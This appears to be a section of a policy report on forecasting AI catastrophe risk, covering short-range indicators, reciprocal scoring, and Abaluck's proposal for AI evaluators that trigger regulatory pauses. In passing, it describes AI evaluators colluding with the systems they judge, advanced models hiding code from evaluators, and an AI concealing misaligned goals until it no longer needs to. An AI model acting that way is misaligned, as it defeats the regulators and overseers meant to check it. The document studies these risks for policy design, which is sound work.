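Nobody can check a forecast about 2050 in time to correct a policy that starts in 2028. A panel can therefore also forecast outcomes over the next few years, such as whether inspectors find an undeclared training run, how much computing power goes to safety research, or how many serious AI incidents occur. Economists have used this approach to estimate how childhood programmes affect people as adults from early results that correlate with later ones. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* also cites simulations in which governments could rely on short-range forecasts with little loss, provided they could change course as new information came in.

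That condition is serious for AI because a government can adjust a carbon tax every year but can't reverse an AI takeover. The early results also have to reflect how the treaty works. For example, a treaty might reduce the number of reported incidents because companies moved their riskiest work out of inspectors' sight, and a panel that forecast only the number of reports would count this as success. Several indicators that rely on different evidence would be better, because hiding the evidence for one would not hide it for all of them.

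### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting another group's median forecast, gives them a reason to work hard on questions whose answers nobody can check. If everyone expects the others to look for the truth, the best way to match them is to look for it too.

Karger and colleagues found reciprocal scoring about as accurate as ordinary scoring, which scores people on what happened. In the same experiment, they told a third group that nobody would score its forecasts, and that group was less accurate than the other two. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, ordinary scoring worked slightly better than reciprocal scoring.

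They also used the method on questions whose answers can't be checked. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how 13 policies would change the number of American COVID-19 deaths. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They expected the most effective option, a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, to save more than 40,000 lives in 2020.

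Later research supports part of the ranking. Both the forecasters and a study of European regions put bans on large gatherings among the least effective measures. But the forecasters ranked a stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders, though most places adopted a less strict version than the one the forecasters judged. The forecasters also expected 280,000 deaths in 2020 without new policies, and the actual figure was almost 379,000. That error is more than twice the largest effect they forecast, which under Prieto's rule is a reason for caution about the size of the effects. The ranking could still be right, since an error in the baseline affects every policy.

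The method would be harder to apply to AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' final median forecast was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. If organisers made each side a team, a sceptic would earn the most by writing 20%, whatever they believed. Mixing the two sides would solve that problem, but each team's median would then depend on how many sceptics the organisers invited.

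Reciprocal scoring also gives people a reason to ignore information that the other team lacks. Karger and colleagues suggest using teams large enough that someone on the other team will probably know it too. That works for an obscure news article but not for a secret result inside an AI company, which may be the most important evidence available.

### AI forecasts as a tripwire

Abaluck proposes that a government agency or its contractor build several AI forecasters, called evaluators, with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each evaluator would forecast the chance of particular disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company went ahead with its plans. If the chance passed a set level, the regulator would pause the company's work on new frontier models and people would audit it. Work could resume once the forecast risk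 of resuming had fallen for a fixed period. Most existing proposals call for action only after a model shows a dangerous ability, which Abaluck thinks may be too late.

He includes several safeguards. The evaluators would come from different developers, so that they would be less likely to collude with the systems they judged, and companies would not know which evaluators the regulator was using. To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run in secure facilities without an outside connection and release only probabilities and a sealed explanation for the regulator. Companies that hid information would face fines, the loss of their authorisation or criminal charges. Human superforecasters would supplement the evaluators until the evaluators proved equally accurate.

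Whether AI forecasters have reached that point is disputed. Abaluck's analysis finds that the best language models forecast about as well as the median member of the public and worse than superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had caught up with the superforecasters. Dominus replies in *The Copier Line* (2026) that ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, gives forecasters the market price on some of its questions, and that none of the 527 forecasters tested has clearly beaten that price. Evaluators forecasting an engineered pandemic would have no market price to copy. Language models also greatly overestimated the chance of rare events in Lee and colleagues' simulated city, and evaluators with the same bias could trigger pauses constantly.

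The design would also make that bias hard to notice. When an evaluator forecasts a high risk, the regulator stops the work, so nobody finds out whether the forecast was too high. A disaster might expose a forecast that was too low, because the company would have gone ahead. Abaluck proposes testing evaluators on more frequent events, such as the scores of unreleased models and small security incidents. Those tests would show whether evaluators use inside information well, but not whether a 10% forecast of disaster should have been 1%.

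The regulator must also decide how to combine risks and where to set the limit. Abaluck mentions using the largest of the separate risks as the headline figure. If a company's work carried three independent risks of 4% each, that figure would be 4%, but the chance of at least one disaster would be 11.5%. He leaves the limit for later work, though he says a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would call for immediate action. He also accepts that nobody could entirely prevent advanced models from hiding code from the evaluators.

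Abaluck's most important concession is that counterfactual forecasts matter more for decisions than the forecasts his evaluators would make. The evaluators estimate the danger of going ahead, which is the input with the widest range in the table above, but not how a pause would change that danger. Abaluck argues that the effect of a pause depends heavily on its details, so a high forecast can show that some action is needed without showing which. That is reasonable if the first response is an audit. It is weaker support for an automatic pause, which Gan's model suggests could raise the risk if the company did no safety research in the meantime.

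The AI Futures Project describes a similar cap on risk, with human assessors in place of AI. It considers this the ideal form of regulation but warns that companies would pressure the assessors and that a government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. It therefore proposes starting with rules on how companies divide their computing power, which inspectors can check without agreeing on a probability.

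### The case against the numbers

Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to guide policy. Much of this criticism is right. Changing a single input within the range of published opinion can move the estimate of $169,000 per life above to as little as $33,000 or as much as $10 million. The 75%, 40% and 15% figures also all come from the AI Futures Project, which campaigns for slower development, and Gan based both of his models on its 75% example. A reader who saw the figures in four papers could easily mistake them for independent evidence.

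Advocates may also be tempted to raise a forecast because they think underestimating a catastrophe is worse than overestimating it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends that forecasters report what they believe and leave policymakers to decide how cautious to be. If officials ignore any risk below 1%, researchers should explain why a 0.5% risk matters rather than call it 2%. Exaggerating might win one argument, but it would leave people with no reason to trust later forecasts.

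Some researchers look for policies that don't depend on a precise probability. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) proposes a limit on how fast a company may develop a risky technology. The limit adapts over time and works however the company learns about the danger. The paper leaves the strictness of the limit to democratic debate, and people in that debate would still need some view of the danger. Gan's guarantees similarly replace a probability of catastrophe with a minimum productivity for safety research, which someone has to estimate.

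Others want governments to prepare now and decide later. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose avoiding heavy regulation in the short term while building the government's ability to regulate if the need becomes clear. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) offer 23 recommendations that they think governments are unlikely to regret. They write in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides.

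Under the formula, this approach has the advantage that the world coordinates only where coordination does the most good. Preparation that governments use only when the danger becomes plain is the 0.4-point case in the invented worlds. The approach fails if the danger becomes plain too late. Kokotajlo worries that an AI with the wrong goals would hide them until it no longer needed to, in which case there might be no warning. How long to wait therefore depends on the chance of a timely warning, which also has to be forecast.

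The best reply to the critics is that governments have to choose anyway, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* points out that a government that doesn't use explicit estimates relies on unstated ones. If a government values a life at $10 million and refuses the $10 trillion treaty on cost grounds, it is acting as if the treaty would lower the risk of losing 800 million people by less than 0.125 percentage points. If it also believes that the treaty would cost 60 million lives by delaying medicine, the threshold rises to about 7.6 points. Two officials who both oppose the treaty may disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is, and asking them for numbers would reveal this.

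The reply doesn't show that the stated numbers are reliable. A government may also refuse a treaty because it doubts that the other side will comply, or because it objects to foreign inspectors on principle. It can express its doubt as a probability of compliance, which negotiators could then try to raise. The objection to inspectors is a value judgement that a forecast can't settle.
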